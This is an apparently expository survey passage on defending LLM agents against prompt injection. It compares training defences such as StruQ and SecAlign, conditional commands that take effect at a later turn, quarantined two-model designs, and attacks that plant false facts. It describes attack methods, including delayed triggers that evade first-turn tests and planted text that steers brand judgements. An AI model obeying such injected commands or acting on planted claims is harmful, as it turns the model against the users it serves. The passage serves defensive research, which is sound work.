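StruQ, short for structured queries, uses special tokens to separate trusted instructions from untrusted data. A filter first deletes those tokens from the untrusted text so that a document can't imitate the boundary. Training then includes examples where the data section contains commands and the answer ignores them. *May I have your Attention?* (2025) explains that SecAlign keeps the markers and the filter but changes the training. The model sees two responses to the same injected text, one following the trusted instruction and the other following the injected one, and learns to prefer the first. OpenAI's instruction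 hierarchy extends the idea to several levels of authority, so that the developer's instructions outrank those in a retrieved document.

The results on known attacks are good. *SecAlign* (2024) reports that the training cut the success rate of the strongest attacks tested from 89% to 1% on one model and from 97% to 8% on another. StruQ's rates were more than four times as high as SecAlign's. *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* (2026) describes one evaluation in which marking the data in the prompt, with no training, cut the success rate from over 50% to below 2%. However, an attacker who knows a fixed marking scheme can imitate it.

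Many published detectors and training methods that had done well on fixed tests failed when researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, according to *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025).

A model that recognises an injected command may still treat the rest of the document unfairly. *The Injection Paradox* (2026) studied product recommendations in which a retrieved document contained an injection promoting one brand. When asked for a verdict on each document, Claude Opus 4.6 identified the injection in every trial, and in 96% it said it would disregard the manipulation and judge the products on their merits. Yet the paper describes safety-trained models suppressing such brands. If that effect is reliable, a company could harm a competitor by planting text that appears to promote it.

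### Commands that take effect later

Most tests of injected commands check whether the model obeys as soon as it reads them. In *Defusing Explosive Prompts*, Szczepaniak, Feldman and colleagues (2026) compared these immediate commands with conditional ones meant to take effect at a later turn of the conversation. Both commands in each pair had the same goal, document and tools, and the researchers counted an attack as successful only if the agent carried out a real action.

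A model with SecAlign training followed none of the immediate commands but 11.8% of the conditional ones, always at the later turn. It would have scored perfectly on a test that stopped after the first turn. On average, the models compared, which included GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, followed 2.4% of immediate commands and 16.5% of conditional ones. In smaller trials on nine commercial agents, with 30 attempts each, conditional commands succeeded 43–83% of the time and simple immediate ones at most 3%.

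The document has the same access to the model in both cases. The difference is that the harmful text stays in the context after the test would normally end, as with the poisoned memories and loops that researchers had to follow for many steps. A sound test must therefore continue the conversation and check the agent's actions as well as its first reply.

Szczepaniak and colleagues trained a detector on conditional commands. It cut the success rate of attacks from 34.3% to 3.0% when they allowed it to flag 5% of harmless documents by mistake. They didn't harden it against attackers who adapt to it, and new wordings may get past it because it recognises the form of the text.

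### Limiting what untrusted text can reach

People who build system-level defences assume that some injected commands will fool the model. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) argues that careful design may keep the whole system secure even then.

One common design uses two models. The privileged model sees the user's request, plans the steps and can use tools, while the quarantined model reads the untrusted documents but can't use tools. The software passes information from the quarantined model into the plan without letting the privileged model read it as text.

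In the cooking assistant described earlier, the privileged model decides from the user's request alone to search for a recipe, extract the ingredients, compare them with the pantry and place an order. The quarantined model then fills in the list of ingredients. A recipe blog might contain a command to send the user's address to a stranger, but the plan has no step that sends addresses, and the command never enters the context in which the assistant chooses its actions. This should also stop a delayed command, provided that the separation continues through later turns.

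*CARI* (2026) lists several systems of this type. CaMeL separates data flow from control flow, much as in the cooking example. FIDES attaches a security label to each piece of data and checks the labels before an action. Progent lets developers write rules about which tools an agent may use and when, and IsolateGPT runs untrusted extensions in separate contexts.

These designs suit tasks whose steps are known in advance. An agent that has to read an error message before deciding what to do next can't plan every step beforehand. *AgentArmor* (2025) points out that separating planning from execution also causes difficulty because users sometimes want an agent to follow instructions in a document, such as a program's setup guide. Someone then has to decide which documents the agent may take instructions from, and the isolation no longer protects against those documents.

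### False facts contain no command

The isolated cooking assistant will still order a dangerous ingredient if the blog lists one, because the false value passes through the unchanged plan just as a correct one would. Schlichtkrull (2025), in *Attacks by Content*, calls this an attack by content and argues that defences against hidden commands don't stop it. A SecAlign-trained model has learned to treat a document as data, but it still uses that data to inform its answer. Some detectors also miss these attacks because of how they work. DataSentinel, for example, gives the model a test instruction along with the document and raises an alarm if the document overrides it. A document that contains only a false claim doesn't override the instruction, so it raises no alarm.

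Planting a false claim in a document doesn't always change a model's answer. *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* cites an experiment in which eight code-review models read comments falsely stating that someone had already audited the code, and the comments made no significant difference to the verdicts. Those models could inspect the code themselves, but a model usually can't verify a claim about a company's new telephone number.

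In simulated tasks with tools, *Beyond Belief* (2026) found that models sometimes acted on false notices even when they had explicitly said they distrusted them. Warning the models in advance helped only partly. Fine-tuning reduced the harm from attacks that weren't in the training data, but how much it protected a model and how much it worsened performance on legitimate tasks depended on the model and on how the researchers ran the test.

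RobustRAG offers some protection here because it limits each document's influence on the answer, whether the document contains a command or a false statement. It still needs honest documents that address the same point. If the attacker's page is the only one that names an emergency travel provider, there is no other name to outweigh the false one. Schlichtkrull proposes that agents check claims against other evidence and consider how trustworthy each source is, as human fact-checkers do. These checks may still miss the attack described in *Factual Yet One-Sided* (2026), in which every planted document is accurate but supports the same side of a disputed question.
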